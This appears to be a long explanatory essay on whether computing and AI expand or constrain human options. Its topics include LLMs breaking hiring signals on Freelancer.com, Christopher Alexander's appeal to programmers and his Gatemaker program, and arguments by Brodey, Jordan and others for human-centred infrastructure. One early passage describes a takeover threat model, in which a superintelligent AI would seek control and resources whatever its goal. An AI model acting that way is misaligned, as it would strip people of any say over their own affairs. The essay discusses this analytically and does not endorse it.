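# Whether Advanced Computing Would Expand or Constrain Human Possibilities

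## What does it mean to say that computing widens or narrows human possibilities?

Advanced computing, especially artificial intelligence (AI), changes what people can bring about in their own lives and in their societies. Computer scientists, economists, philosophers and at least one architect disagree about whether it will leave people with more options or fewer. Part of the disagreement is about whether programmers should aim to create capable machines or good surroundings for people to live and work in. The rest is about AI systems far more capable than any person, which might give nearly everyone things that nobody can have today, or might leave people with no say in what happens to them.

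The word "possibilities" covers several different things in these arguments. A website for odd programming jobs is a good place to pull them apart.

### The freelancer's cover letter

On Freelancer.com, employers post one-off tasks, such as designing a website, and programmers apply with a short written proposal and a price. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses the site's records to study what happened when large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let programmers write those proposals with almost no effort.

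Before LLMs, tailoring a proposal closely to a job took time. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another raised a worker's chance of getting the job by as much as bidding $26 less would have, on a site where bids in the sample ran from $30 to $250. Employers valued tailoring because it predicted effort, which in turn predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. Economists call this signalling. In the standard account, which goes back to Michael Spence's work of 1973, a signal is informative when good workers can produce it more easily than bad ones. Anyone on the site could have improved their chances by working harder on their proposals, but only the more able programmers found it worth the trouble.

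In April 2023 the site added its own AI writing tool. Among the proposals that workers wrote with it, the more tailored ones tended to reflect less effort. After LLMs came into wide use, tailored proposals across the market no longer predicted that workers would finish the job.

A programmer among the weakest fifth on the site, who never used to bother with a careful letter, can now send one that looks as good as anybody's. A programmer among the ablest fifth can send one too, but she can no longer use it to show a stranger that she is worth her price. Her record on the site is a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, account for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

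To estimate the loss, they fitted a model to the market before LLMs and simulated who would get the work if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%. Workers' surplus, meaning what they gain from the market beyond their costs, falls by 4% even though they no longer spend time writing proposals. Employers gain less than 1%, because lower wages roughly make up for worse hires. These figures come from a simulated extreme case, not observed hires, and the model deliberately leaves out other effects of LLMs, such as making programmers faster. The site's records are good evidence that the signal broke down. The simulated percentages are a reasonable guide to who loses as a result on this site, but a much weaker guide to the size of the loss in other labour markets.

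### Possible for whom?

Something is *technically possible* if somebody with the right equipment and knowledge could do it. LLMs widened this range. A decade ago, nobody could produce a polished, tailored letter in seconds. People usually mean this sense when they say that technology expands possibilities, but it doesn't establish what any particular person can do.

A person's *feasible options* are the outcomes she could bring about, given her means, her knowledge, her rights and the actions of others. In the freelancers' case, the actions of others matter most. The able programmer can still take every action she could before, and more, but she has lost an outcome. Getting a job at a price that reflects her skill depended on weaker programmers not sending letters like hers, and now they send them. The same can happen with any option whose value depends on other people not using it.

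*Collective options* are the outcomes that a group could bring about together. A new technique can remove some of these outcomes even as it lets every member do more, because a group can bring about only what its members will keep to, and the technique may make cheating easy or undetectable. For example, the freelancers could still all agree to write their own letters, which would restore the signal. But an employer has no reliable way to tell which letters the workers wrote themselves, so each freelancer would gain by cheating and the agreement would collapse, even though every combination of actions that was open to the group before is still open.

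The group may find a replacement, such as supervised skills tests run by Freelancer.com. But until somebody designs the tests, pays for them and persuades employers to trust them, the group cannot reach the old outcome, even though no law or machine prevents it.

### Losing an option and losing a say

The able programmer has lost an option, but she can still move to another site, complain to this one, or campaign for different hiring rules. *Disempowerment* is the loss of this ability to influence what happens to oneself and one's society. It can happen even as people's options grow. A population under a ruler it could neither advise nor remove might have more goods and pastimes to choose from than any people in history. It would still be disempowered, because the ruler could take them all away at any time.

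Many of the most serious warnings about AI concern human disempowerment. Some writers expect AI systems to seize power. Others expect people to lose influence gradually instead, as AI replaces them in work, culture and government.

Most of these warnings concern *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. This could be one machine with its own aims or a large number of separate services, and much of the disagreement is about this difference. The economist Jakub Growiec describes a system that would very probably try to take control whatever its final goal, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer threats. The engineer Eric Drexler instead writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that "intelligence is a resource, not an entity." He argues that people can direct even superintelligent capabilities through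 structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas.

The sort of AI Drexler describes is *steerable AI*, meaning that people direct its capabilities through bounded tasks and workflows, and the system has no aims of its own. Suppose a city needs a bridge. One AI service proposes twenty designs, another tests them against wind and load, and a third estimates what they would cost. The engineers and the council choose one, and the services' work ends. Each service might outdo every human engineer alive, yet no part of the system would have its own goal of building a bridge. Whether very capable systems would stay like this is a hard empirical question, and defining superintelligence as either an agent or a tool assumes the answer.

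### What computing is for, and who will decide

The dispute about purpose is the older of the two, and a person can take a side in it without having an opinion on superintelligence. The architect Christopher Alexander, whose ideas about design programmers had borrowed, argued in a keynote address to them that their real task was to help people make good places to live. A program can be excellently engineered and do nothing to help with that. Freelancer.com faced a small version of the same choice. It built a tool that wrote proposals, but it could have built one that helped programmers show employers what they could do. Better engineering would not have fixed the writing tool, because the better it wrote, the less an employer could learn about a programmer from a proposal.

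The dispute about superintelligence is about what will happen. Drexler expects superintelligent systems to vastly expand what people can design and produce, and therefore what they can choose. His opponents expect people to lose their influence over events, no matter what the systems produce.

The aims of computing and people's freedom to choose them depend on each other. Alexander urges a purpose on the people who build computer systems, which makes sense only if they can choose what to aim at. The dispute about superintelligence is partly about whether people will keep that choice. What builders aim at now also affects how much choice anyone has later. A company that builds bounded services leaves decisions with the people who use them, while a company that builds systems to act alone for months at a time hands many of those decisions to the systems.

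Even today, the choice may be more limited than it looks. If Freelancer.com had refused to build its writing tool, its users could have pasted the job description into ChatGPT instead.

### Does technology leave the choice open?

Growiec thinks that the technology of a given time determines which decisions are possible but does not force people to make any of them. He rejects technological determinism, the doctrine that technology develops by itself and beyond human control, on the grounds that chance plays too large a part in events and that people have carried out, or at least taken part in, every technological change so far. He also rejects the opposite view, that societies simply get what they choose.

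There is some historical evidence for his view. Around 500 BC, Athens was a democracy of perhaps 250,000 to 300,000 inhabitants, while the Persian Empire governed 17 to 35 million people from the centre. Early twenty-first-century technology sustains both a representative democracy of some 325 million people in the United States and centralised rule over about 1.4 billion in China. Better technology made democracy possible on the scale of a continent, but evidently large states can still be governed without it.

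Competition may force people into one option even when technology leaves others open. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to release a new AI system now or test it for another year. In this made-up scoring, each gets 3 if both test and 1 if both release. If only one releases, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company scores higher by releasing, whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3 if the rival tests, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival releases). So both release and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had tested.

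Now suppose the two companies sign an agreement that takes 2 points from any company that releases early. Releasing early now earns a company 2 points if its rival tests and −1 if its rival also releases early. Testing still earns 3 and 0 in those cases, so it is now the better move in both. The agreement changed which move is better without changing the AI system.

Growiec would not dispute any of this. He names coordination failures and hierarchy as the two great limits on decisions besides technology itself. He expects a handful of company heads or politicians to launch a superintelligence as soon as somebody can build one, whatever the public fears, partly because each would hate to see a rival do it first. The objection is therefore compatible with his claim about technology, but it removes most of the reassurance the claim might have offered. The agreement in the example works only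 if it covers every serious competitor and somebody can check that they comply. Otherwise, a company that holds out may go out of business, leaving only the companies that did not hold out, even if nobody chose that result.

His other ground, that people have had a hand in every technological change, will not hold forever, as he recognises. It weakens if AI systems start to do the research that produces their successors. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR reported on 5 November 2026 that development there was already running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to help from AI. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders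 cannot judge how good the case is.

Other measurements from late 2026 show AI doing much better on some tasks than on others. In *GPT-6 Astra*, which launched its model in September, OpenAI claimed a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The company reports much lower figures for its own research work. In October, AI agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes humans as still central. METR's newest tests, published on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), include tasks that call for judgment. In one, the models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's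 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Systems with this record do not yet meet the definition of superintelligence.

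## Why did Christopher Alexander ask programmers to build good places to live?

In October 1996 the architect Christopher Alexander gave the keynote address at OOPSLA, a large annual conference for programmers, in San Jose, California. Programmers had taken from his books a method of writing down good design ideas, and they wanted to hear what else he had that might be useful. Alexander (1996), in *The Origins of Pattern Theory*, asked for their help instead. He wanted them to write software with which people everywhere could make good places to live. His argument goes like this:

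1. Some places sustain the people who live in them and others do not, and which places do so is a matter of fact.
2. Most of what people have built since about the Second World War does not, and living among it harms them.
3. A good place can come only from a process that starts with what is already there and fits each new part to it. The people who use a place know it best, so they must do much of the fitting.
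4. The world contains far too much space for architects to deal with, and persuasion is too slow.
5. Software is easy to copy and can adapt to each place where somebody uses it, so it could reach all of that space.
6. Programmers know how to write such software, and architects are not trying to. So programmers should take on the job.

Alexander's request depends almost entirely on the claim that the quality of a place is a matter of fact. If it is not, the software would spread his personal taste to the world's two billion buildings.

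### What programmers borrowed and what they left behind

A *pattern*, in Alexander's sense, is a short description of a recurring problem in buildings or towns and the core of a solution that people can adapt. In one well-known pattern, the problem is that people avoid rooms with windows on only one side, and the solution is to bring daylight into every room from two sides. *A Pattern Language*, which Alexander and his colleagues published in 1977, has 253 patterns, ranging from the layout of whole regions to the inside of a room. *Christopher Alexander's A Pattern Language* (Dawes and Ostwald, 2017) explains that each pattern lists the larger patterns it helps to complete and the smaller ones that complete it. These links make the collection a language because they show people how to combine patterns into a building.

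Programmers were soon writing patterns of their own. Bryant (2013), a programmer who worked with Alexander, traces the movement to a 1987 paper by Kent Beck and Ward Cunningham, which gave users five rules for designing their own screens, such as a separate window for each task. Cunningham later invented the wiki, the kind of website behind Wikipedia, so that programmers could collect their patterns in one place, according to Mehaffy (2020), in *Is it Time to Revive the Pattern Language?*

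Alexander warned his audience that he did not know their field. He thought the pattern format was useful, but he found three things missing from the software patterns he had read. The first was a moral aim. His own group kept asking when a place is good for the people in it. The second was coherence, meaning that whatever people built with a pattern language should hang together as a whole. The third was a generative language, one that would let people produce coherent buildings without an expert to put the pieces together. To test this, the group gave draft languages to people and asked them to design imaginary campuses. Many drafts were full of good ideas but failed, because the campuses had nice features here and there and did not hang together. Alexander had not heard of anyone testing a set of software patterns in this way.

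Alexander accepted that patterns could make a program better, but that might mean only that it was more technically efficient. He wanted to know whether the program made human life better. For example, a new version of a program that lays out apartment blocks might run in a minute instead of an hour, never crash, and fit 10% more apartments onto a site by leaving half of them without sunlight. It would be more efficient but worse for the residents, and a programmer who tested it for speed, errors and floor space would not discover the problem. Alexander told the audience that they were close to being "guns for hire," technicians who make anything work for anyone.

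### Ten thousand years of work

Alexander estimated the world's construction at between 10^12 and 10^13 square feet. Adding the streets, gardens, farms and other outdoor space that people shape brought the total to about 10^14 square feet, roughly the land area of the United States. He said all the world's architects could design at most 10^10 square feet a year. At that rate, the whole area would take them about 10,000 years. He wanted the job done within a generation, which he took as 25 years. In that time, architects could design 2.5 × 10^11 square feet, or a quarter of one percent of the total.

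He gave no sources for these figures, and few people would ask an architect to design farmland. But the conclusion would hold even if the figures were far off. If only buildings count, architects would still need between 100 and 1,000 years.

The sum shows that architects can't fix the world one project at a time, but not that software could. Alexander had expected his patterns to spread by themselves, and he gave up on persuasion because, by his own estimate, they had influenced only a few thousand buildings. Building codes and mortgage rules are other ways to reach many buildings, and they already shape most new houses in rich countries. Alexander knew that such rules mattered, and he told the programmers that he spent most of his time trying to change how contracts, money and management work in construction.

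These may be a bigger obstacle than the shortage of designers. The Making of Making Sense's *At Any Given Moment in a Process* (2022) describes a fight over a concert hall at the Eishin school in Japan. Alexander wanted solid columns for the acoustics and the building's warmth, while the contractor wanted hollow ones that would look the same. They settled on columns that were solid up to the second floor. Both men knew what the design was, so a better design program would have made no difference.

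### Instructions that work like genes

Genes direct a process of growth in which each step depends on the results of earlier ones, without containing a picture of the finished animal. Alexander wanted software to act in towns as genes act in organisms. People everywhere would use the same instructions but get different results, because each place would give them a different start. This would turn an impossible job into two billion small ones, each done by somebody who knew the site. His one condition was that the software leave each person in control of decisions about his or her own place.

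Alexander got the idea from traditional builders, who followed sequences of instructions, some with half a dozen steps and some with as many as 50. Thousands of people could use the same sequence, called a *generative process*, without building the same house twice. Alexander thought his group had lost this idea in his 1977 book because they had put all their effort into the individual patterns and neglected the order in which people should use them.

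After the speech, Alexander's office built Gatemaker, a program that takes the user through 17 steps to design a gate. The user first decides where the gate will stand, then how wide the opening should be, then how massive the gate should look. The wall comes next, followed by the gateposts. Later steps cover the shape of the sky above the gate, the pattern on its leaves and the ornament along the wall. Someone who started by choosing a gate from a catalogue might have to knock down part of the wall to fit it.

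Alexander called a good step a *structure-preserving transformation*. It keeps the existing whole and adds detail to it, as when an acorn grows into an oak. He held that living places can arise only in this way, and that ordinary designers fail because they move parts around almost at random, hoping to find a good arrangement. Working step by step might matter because it leaves far fewer options to examine. If each of the 17 steps offered five choices, there would be 5^17, or about 763 billion, possible gates, but someone who settled each step before the next would have to look at only 85 choices.

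The saving is real only if a good early choice does not rule out better ones later. A user might pick the most natural spot for the gate at step one and discover at step five that it has no room for decent posts. Bryant dismisses this worry, arguing that the aim is only to make the best gate for one particular place. But a bad start can also keep the user from making that gate, so the steps have to be in the right order, and somebody has to find that order by trial.

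### Is the quality of a place a matter of fact?

*Living structure* is Alexander's term for the quality that makes a place sustain the people in it. He found fifteen geometric properties in places that had it, including features at many sizes, thick boundaries between parts, and gaps that have a good shape of their own. He described such places as made up of *centers*, parts of a space that stand out enough to point at. A window is a center, and how much life it has depends on the panes inside it and the wall around it, which are also centers.

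To find out which of two things had more life, Alexander asked people which one made them feel more whole in its presence, or which was the better picture of their true self, rather than which they liked. If they found the question odd, he asked them to answer anyway. He reported that 80–90% of people gave the same answer. *Beautimeter* (Jiang, 2024) recounts two of these surveys. In 1992, 89 of 110 architecture students at Berkeley said that a slum house in Bangkok had more life than a postmodern tower, and none chose the tower. At a conference in 1985, 99 of 100 people chose a blue wooden bench over a grey steel stool.

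Others have had weaker results. The newsletter post *Mirror-of-the-Self Results* describes an informal repeat with about two dozen readers, 65% of whom chose the bench. With so few people, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 45% to 85%, but 99% would be very surprising. The readers preferred a modern cylindrical house to the turf-roofed cottage that Alexander preferred, by 53% to 47%, and 69% chose a ramshackle "hippie" house over the English manor that he thought had more life.

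Agreement of 80–90% also proves less than it seems to. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* reports that, in research on taste generally, individual differences commonly explain at least half the variation in people's judgments. If exactly half of what people feel about objects came from qualities that affect everybody alike and half from personal quirks, with both halves following a bell curve, then a large crowd choosing between two random objects would be equally likely to produce a majority of any size from 50% to 100%. One pair in five would produce agreement of 90% or more, and another one in five would split the crowd 60–40 or closer. Anyone who chose striking pairs could therefore get Alexander's figures even if taste were half personal.

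Alexander answered people who disagreed with him in passages from his later book *The Nature of Order*, collected in *An empirical test for comparing the degree of life of different centers*. He wrote that the question has nothing to do with everyday liking, and that observers who keep asking it gradually give up their own peculiar ideas of beauty. This may be true, as it is of wine tasters. But if untrained people who disagree don't yet count, and trained people have learned from Alexander's own examples, he might have taught them to agree. The newsletter's author, who had taken a class on the subject, raises this possibility about the class's own answers. A fair experiment would train a second group just as carefully on the opposite choices. If that group came to agree as strongly, training would explain the agreement.

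Jiang looked for a less personal way of judging. He gave ChatGPT 46 pairs of images, mostly from Alexander's book, and asked it to score them on the fifteen properties. Its scores matched Alexander's preference in 41 pairs. But the prompt named Alexander and his properties, and the image he preferred was always on the left, so a program that always chose the left-hand image would have matched him in all 46. The result shows that ChatGPT can apply Alexander's standards fairly well, which is useful to anyone who shares them, but it doesn't show that the standards are right.

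*Architecture and the Self* provides better evidence. In its experiment, people read Chinese philosophical texts about the authentic self, then compared pairs of images, and they strongly preferred the images with living structure. Those less open to outside influence were more likely to feel that such images were connected to themselves, which is hard to explain if people like the images only because others do.

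Even complete agreement might be a shared illusion, so Alexander's most important claim for his tests is that the answers match how well things work. He said that car parks where people feel more whole also tend to be ones where the cars move well and the security problems are solved. Someone could check this by counting collisions and thefts, without asking anyone about wholeness. He gave no such figures in the speech, and Dawes and Ostwald report the criticism that most of his earlier patterns have never been properly tested either. All this makes it likely that people share some of their responses to places and that Alexander noticed some of what they respond to, but it doesn't justify calling people mistaken when they prefer the steel stool.

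### A program for making a gate

Days after the speech, Alexander's team met Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and Sun agreed to pay for a research project. The project produced Gatemaker, a program that Bryant wrote in England. He showed Alexander the latest version each day. Bryant says they threw away 90% of the code because they dropped every feature that did not improve the experience of using the program.

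The user picked a photograph of a real site and drew a gate on top of it. The program never changed the picture by itself. Before each step, a full screen of text described something that might be about to emerge, such as two massive posts where the gate meets the wall. Alexander and Bryant had tried giving instructions, but even polite ones sounded like shouted commands. Users could skip any step, and they could apply Alexander's comparison test within the program by flipping between two versions of a drawing to see which had more feeling.

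Guests at Joy's office in Aspen, Colorado, tried it for several days. The musician Peter Gabriel, who had hardly ever drawn anything, made what Bryant calls a very good gate. But he felt the sequence was driving him along, and he wanted to stop and study. Bryant says the computer scientists found it surprising and soon forgot about it.

Then the project ran out of support. Sun was about to build software patterns into its Java products, but Alexander's team did not want to help with that, and attention had turned to the web boom. Bryant spent several years proposing an online version, but no company was interested. He later put a reconstruction on the web himself, and by 2020 he was running a new initiative called Beautiful Software at a school led by Alexander's former students and colleagues.

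Bryant describes one real gate designed with the program. The artist Olga Volchkova worked through the 17 steps, memorised them, and then redrew her design with ordinary art materials. A carpenter built the gate from her sketch, making small adjustments on site. This shows that a person can use the sequence to design a gate that gets built. But Volchkova had classical training and Peter Gabriel had tutoring, and nobody compared their gates with ones they might have designed without the program.

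Volchkova herself thought sequences were almost useless to people who had not learned from someone already trained. Alexander's earlier experience supports this view. In the 1980s his office wrote workbooks of sequences, including a 44-step one for houses in an Israeli village, and trained assistants usually had to be on hand to help.

If every user needs a teacher, the world could run short of teachers just as it had run short of architects. But the numbers are less discouraging than Alexander's. A teacher who trained 100 people a year for 25 years would train 2,500, so 800,000 teachers could train one person for each of the two billion buildings. That would be a large but feasible profession. Most of the work would then be teaching, and software would play only a small part.

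### Can a guarantee leave people free?

Alexander promised that the new sequences would come with a "built-in guarantee of well-formed results," but he also required that people keep control over what they make. These goals are hard to combine, because a program can guarantee good gates only by preventing users from making gates that fail its standards. Gatemaker let users ignore any advice they disliked, so they kept control but had no guarantee of a good gate.

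Alexander could have replied that a sequence still allows an infinite variety of designs, just as the rules of grammar allow an infinite number of sentences. But an infinite range can still leave out what somebody wants, and an endless supply of cottages would not satisfy the newsletter readers who chose the cylindrical house. Critics made the same complaint about his earlier work. Dawes and Ostwald list 28 criticisms, including the objection that he offered people freedom on condition that they followed his rules. Bhatt (2010) reports in *Christopher Alexander's pattern language* that building contractors and do-it-yourself homeowners took to the patterns anyway, while academics often rejected them as authoritarian.

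The homeowners had a point, because a book or program with narrow ideas about houses gives new options to someone who could not design a house at all, as long as she can ignore it when she disagrees. It becomes a constraint if the bank will lend only on houses that the program approves, or if every local builder has forgotten how to work without it. So however programmers design the software, whether people stay in control depends partly on banks, builders and planning offices.

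### Copying mistakes

A bad rule in a popular design program would spoil every house that people make with it until somebody notices, while an architect with a bad habit may spoil a few dozen. Alexander saw part of this danger, since he had hope only for software that would create life. But he did not explain what would make good programs spread faster than bad ones.

Chen and Cheng (2026) explain in *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* that Alexander's *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964) described how traditional builders corrected their mistakes. When a roof leaked, the person who got wet was often the one who mended it. Software lacks this safeguard because the programmer doesn't live under the roof and may never hear about the leak. The customer for a design program is often a developer who will sell the apartments and never live in one, so a program that makes gloomy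 apartments cheaply could sell very well.

Software that is used everywhere may also make everything alike. Chen and Cheng had a large language model repeatedly rebuild a system for managing software projects, with automatic checks to enforce their team's own conventions. When they relied on written instructions alone, the model kept breaking the same kinds of rules. Of the eight rules it broke in the most places, six concerned the team's local way of writing tests. They think the model falls back on whatever is most common in the code it learned from, although their counts cannot establish the cause. If a program for designing houses did the same, it would produce the average house everywhere, even when given good local instructions. This evidence comes from one software project, so it is only a reason to watch for the same fault in programs that design buildings.

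### From buildings to programs

Alexander admitted that he had not tested his ideas on code. He suggested that a good program is one whose code gives the reader the deepest feeling of wholeness. This suggestion seems to be the weakest part of the speech, because people live in buildings, but hardly anyone who depends on a program sees its code. A bank could write a program with beautiful code and still use it to deny loans to the wrong people.

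Thirty years later, Chen and Cheng took up his three demands. They think they have met the demand for generativity, because the model can rebuild their system from written specifications as often as they like. They claim coherence only in the sense that checks confirm that the parts fit together, and they leave open whether the result has the wholeness Alexander meant. They argue that no automatic check can decide whether a program makes life better, because such a check can only compare the program with what somebody has already written down. People have to judge whether what they wrote down suits the world. Chen and Cheng propose regular reviews for this but have not yet put them into practice.

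Alexander's moral demand rests on programmers' influence and doesn't depend on a theory of geometry. In 1996 he could already point to their programs in factories, transport, publishing and medical diagnosis. The computer scientist Michael Jordan has since asked for an "intelligent infrastructure" that serves people, without appealing to living structure. But Alexander's test of whether something is good for people is harder to transfer to software. Someone can compare two rooms in an afternoon by standing in each and asking whether she feels more whole. A programmer can't find out this way whether a payment system or a news feed is good for people, because it affects millions who never meet, some of them years later.

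## How have computer scientists and critics argued for human environments over human-like machines?

Alexander asked programmers to help people make better buildings. Other critics think that computing should improve the whole *human environment*, meaning the places, tools and institutions in which people live and act, and that building a machine with a human-like mind is a poor way to do this. The psychiatrist Warren Brodey argued for this in 1967, when computers were just becoming cheap enough to control a room. The statistician and computer scientist Michael Jordan did so in 2018, and again with several co-authors in 2021. The writer Evgeny Morozov took up the subject in 2024. They disagree about what is wrong with the human environment, and therefore about who could fix it.

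### A classroom that learns from its pupils

In *Soft Architecture*, Brodey argued that rigid machines were narrowing human behaviour to fit their controls. He gave the example of a school that sets its thermostat for an ideal child. A pupil who feels too hot soon learns that his discomfort doesn't count, though no teacher decided to ignore him.

He starts from the claim that surroundings teach people all the time. Even a baby's mattress encourages some movements and discourages others. A machine that responds to only a few commands trains its users to give only those. People had accepted this in exchange for mechanical power, but computers could now sense what someone was doing and adjust. He concludes that designers should build surroundings that learn from the people in them and keep changing as those people change.

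Brodey was strict about what would count as learning. A thermostat uses feedback to correct any departure from a set temperature. A cat does better because it runs to where the mouse will be. Brodey ranked both below self-organizing systems, which stay reliable by continually breaking down and rebuilding, and evolutionary ones, which can also develop new purposes from what used to be noise. Adding gadgets doesn't move a building up this scale. Brodey had visited an expensively automated house where the ringing telephone changed the television channel, and a friend's car locked its doors whenever another car's headlights approached.

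Brodey proposed starting with one man in one room. Instruments would measure the man's pulse, brain waves and movements, and a computer would use the readings to control the light, air, temperature and sound. If his heart sped up, for example, the room might turn redder, which might speed up his heart further. Suppose his pulse rises by 10 beats a minute and the redder light then adds half of each new rise. It adds 5 beats, then 2.5, and so on, until his pulse levels off at 20 above where it began. If the light added as much as each new rise, his pulse would keep climbing until something else stopped it. Brodey planned to adjust the system's sensitivity and delays and see whether the man could learn to bring back a pattern he liked. He reported no results and admitted that nobody yet knew how to build a self-organizing environment.

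The architectural historian Sibyl Moholy-Nagy compared Brodey's intelligent systems to the Gestapo and the CIA. The comparison was extreme, but his plans for the classroom show that she had reason to worry. He wanted a computer to notice when a child was bored and change the lesson. He said teacher and pupil would teach it to do this once they had decided they wanted it. But a responsive room gives its occupants more options only if they can switch the responses off. A ten-year-old whose school has already installed the system can't easily refuse it, and she can no longer keep her boredom private.

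### The white spots on the scan

Brodey's automated house failed even though each gadget did roughly what its maker intended. Jordan experienced the same kind of failure in a hospital. About fourteen years before he wrote about it, a geneticist saw white spots around his unborn child's heart on an ultrasound scan. She told the couple that the spots were markers for Down syndrome and that the risk was now 1 in 20. Amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, would show whether the fetus had the syndrome, but it had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

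Jordan looked up the source of the first number. Researchers in Britain had established the link about ten years earlier, using a lower-resolution scanner than the hospital's. He suspected the spots were noise that the older machine would not have shown. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why diagnoses of Down syndrome had gone up when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the amniocentesis and had a healthy daughter.

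Doctors can give bad advice when they apply a good study's results to scans from a newer, sharper machine, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 100 of every 40,000 fetuses have Down syndrome. The old scanner shows spots in 21 of these 100 and in 399 of the other 39,900, so 21 of the 420 fetuses with spots, or 1 in 20, have the condition. The hospital then buys a sharper scanner, which also shows harmless specks in a tenth of the fetuses that used to look clear. It shows spots in about 29 affected fetuses and 4,349 others, so the true risk is about 1 in 150, but doctors still quote 1 in 20. If every woman with spots on her scan had amniocentesis, doctors would find 15 cases for every miscarriage they caused with the old scanner, but only two with the new one.

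Jordan roughly estimated that thousands of people worldwide got the same diagnosis that day and that some babies died needlessly. His evidence about the scanner was one conversation, but the fault is real, whatever the number of deaths. Database researchers call the missing information *provenance*, meaning where data came from and whether conclusions drawn from it apply in a new setting. Nobody had built a medical system that carried this information from the study to the clinic.

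He told the story in *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, which he posted in 2018 and republished in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2019. In it, he distinguishes three kinds of work that are all called AI. *Human-imitative AI* is the original project of building an entity with human-level intelligence. *Intelligence augmentation* uses computing to extend what people can do, as a search engine extends their memory. *Intelligent infrastructure* is a web of computing, data and physical things that makes human environments safer, more interesting and more supportive. One example would be a medical system that tracked provenance.

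Some researchers think that building a human-like machine would be the best way to get the other two. Jordan replied that this approach had little historical precedent, since chemical engineers never built an artificial chemist to design their factories. He argued that human-imitative AI was neither necessary nor sufficient for good infrastructure, and was a long way off in any case. He called instead for a new branch of engineering. In one of the commentaries the journal published, the computer scientist Barbara Grosz argued that this work would also need experts on people and societies. In his rejoinder, *Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics*, Jordan expressed some sympathy with this view.

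### Making honesty pay

A large language model condenses the writing of a vast number of people, and Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, thinks comparing it to a culture is as valid as comparing it to a single mind. Those people have interests of their own. Search engines also used their work, but sent readers to their websites in return. A chatbot answers the reader directly, so the writer loses the visit. She can still publish whatever she likes, but she can no longer count on her work to bring her an audience.

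More data doesn't solve problems like this, because people may have good reasons to hide what they know. Jordan wants engineers to design rules that give people a reason to be honest. Suppose a shop will stock any new product that passes a trial, and the suppliers know better than the shop which of their products are good. A bad product passes 5% of the time and a good one 80%. If a supplier pays $10 for each trial and earns $200 from a pass, a bad product brings in an average of $10, which only covers the trial. A good product brings in an average of $160, for a profit of $150. But if a pass is worth $1,000, even a bad product makes an average profit of $40, so suppliers will submit as many bad products as they can make.

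Jordan and three colleagues proved a general version of this in 2024. In their setting, suppliers can't profit from bad products if and only if the contract's payoffs are *e-values*. An e-value is calculated from the data and averages at most 1 when the product is bad. In the example, the e-value is the payout divided by the fee. It is 20 after a pass and 0 after a failure, and it averages exactly 1 for a bad product.

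Employers on Freelancer.com could no longer use tailored proposals to tell good programmers from bad ones once LLMs could write the proposals with almost no effort. The site could give employers another way to tell by asking programmers to stake money on finishing the job. But an able programmer with no savings couldn't afford the stake, so a rule that protects employers would take away her chance to prove herself.

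Jordan's main working example is United Masters, a music company. He advised on its design and sits on its board. The company uses machine learning to match musicians with listeners and brands, and a brand pays the musician when it uses a song. More than 1.5 million musicians have signed up, which is evidence that many want such a market. Jordan doesn't say how much they earn, so the example doesn't show that the market supports them.

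### One system for a thousand hospitals

*How AI Fails Us* (2021), which Jordan wrote with Divya Siddarth, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political theorist Danielle Allen and others, is largely about who makes decisions such as setting the rules of these markets. Siddarth and colleagues object to a vision of AI in which machines compete with people, work without them, and depend on the resources of a few large organisations. They think most intelligence comes from people working together, and that this vision wrongly treats it as something one machine can have alone.

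A company that wants its system to beat radiologists at reading scans will improve the system until it does, and has little reason to find out whether a radiologist and a different system could do better together. Once the system can work alone, hospitals have less reason to employ radiologists who might disagree with it. If a thousand hospitals use it, the company decides what counts as a suspicious shadow in all of them, a decision each hospital's department used to make for itself.

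Siddarth and colleagues want funders to support a variety of projects that help people cooperate. They cite Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy, where the government has used online tools to involve citizens in making policy. Both examples show that large systems can leave decisions with many people. But autonomy and concentrated power don't always go together. A washing machine runs by itself but gives its maker no power over the household, while a search engine that waits for every command can give one company a great deal of power over what people read. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that are expensive to build and cheap to copy.

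Advanced AI systems fit that description, and events since 2021 have mostly borne out the worry. In *The AI We Deserve* (Morozov and Eno, 2024), a forum published by Boston Review, the journalist Edward Ongweso Jr. reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon spent twice as much on AI in 2023 as all venture capitalists did. The technologists Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders point out in the same forum that a handful of companies decide in secret how to train the best-known models and which questions they may answer. Concentration is not inevitable, since public alternatives exist, such as SEA-LION, the Singapore government's model for Southeast Asian languages. Schneier and Sanders say more of them are needed.

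### The stone and the spearhead

Morozov's essay, which opens the forum, describes a language-learning app he made. He can't program, but he built it in less than an afternoon with ChatGPT's help. The app links three AI services to write stories full of the words he keeps forgetting, and it once produced sixty stories in fifteen minutes, with hours of audio in six languages. He made it without planning to, after noticing a feature in one of the services and wondering whether he could connect it to the other two.

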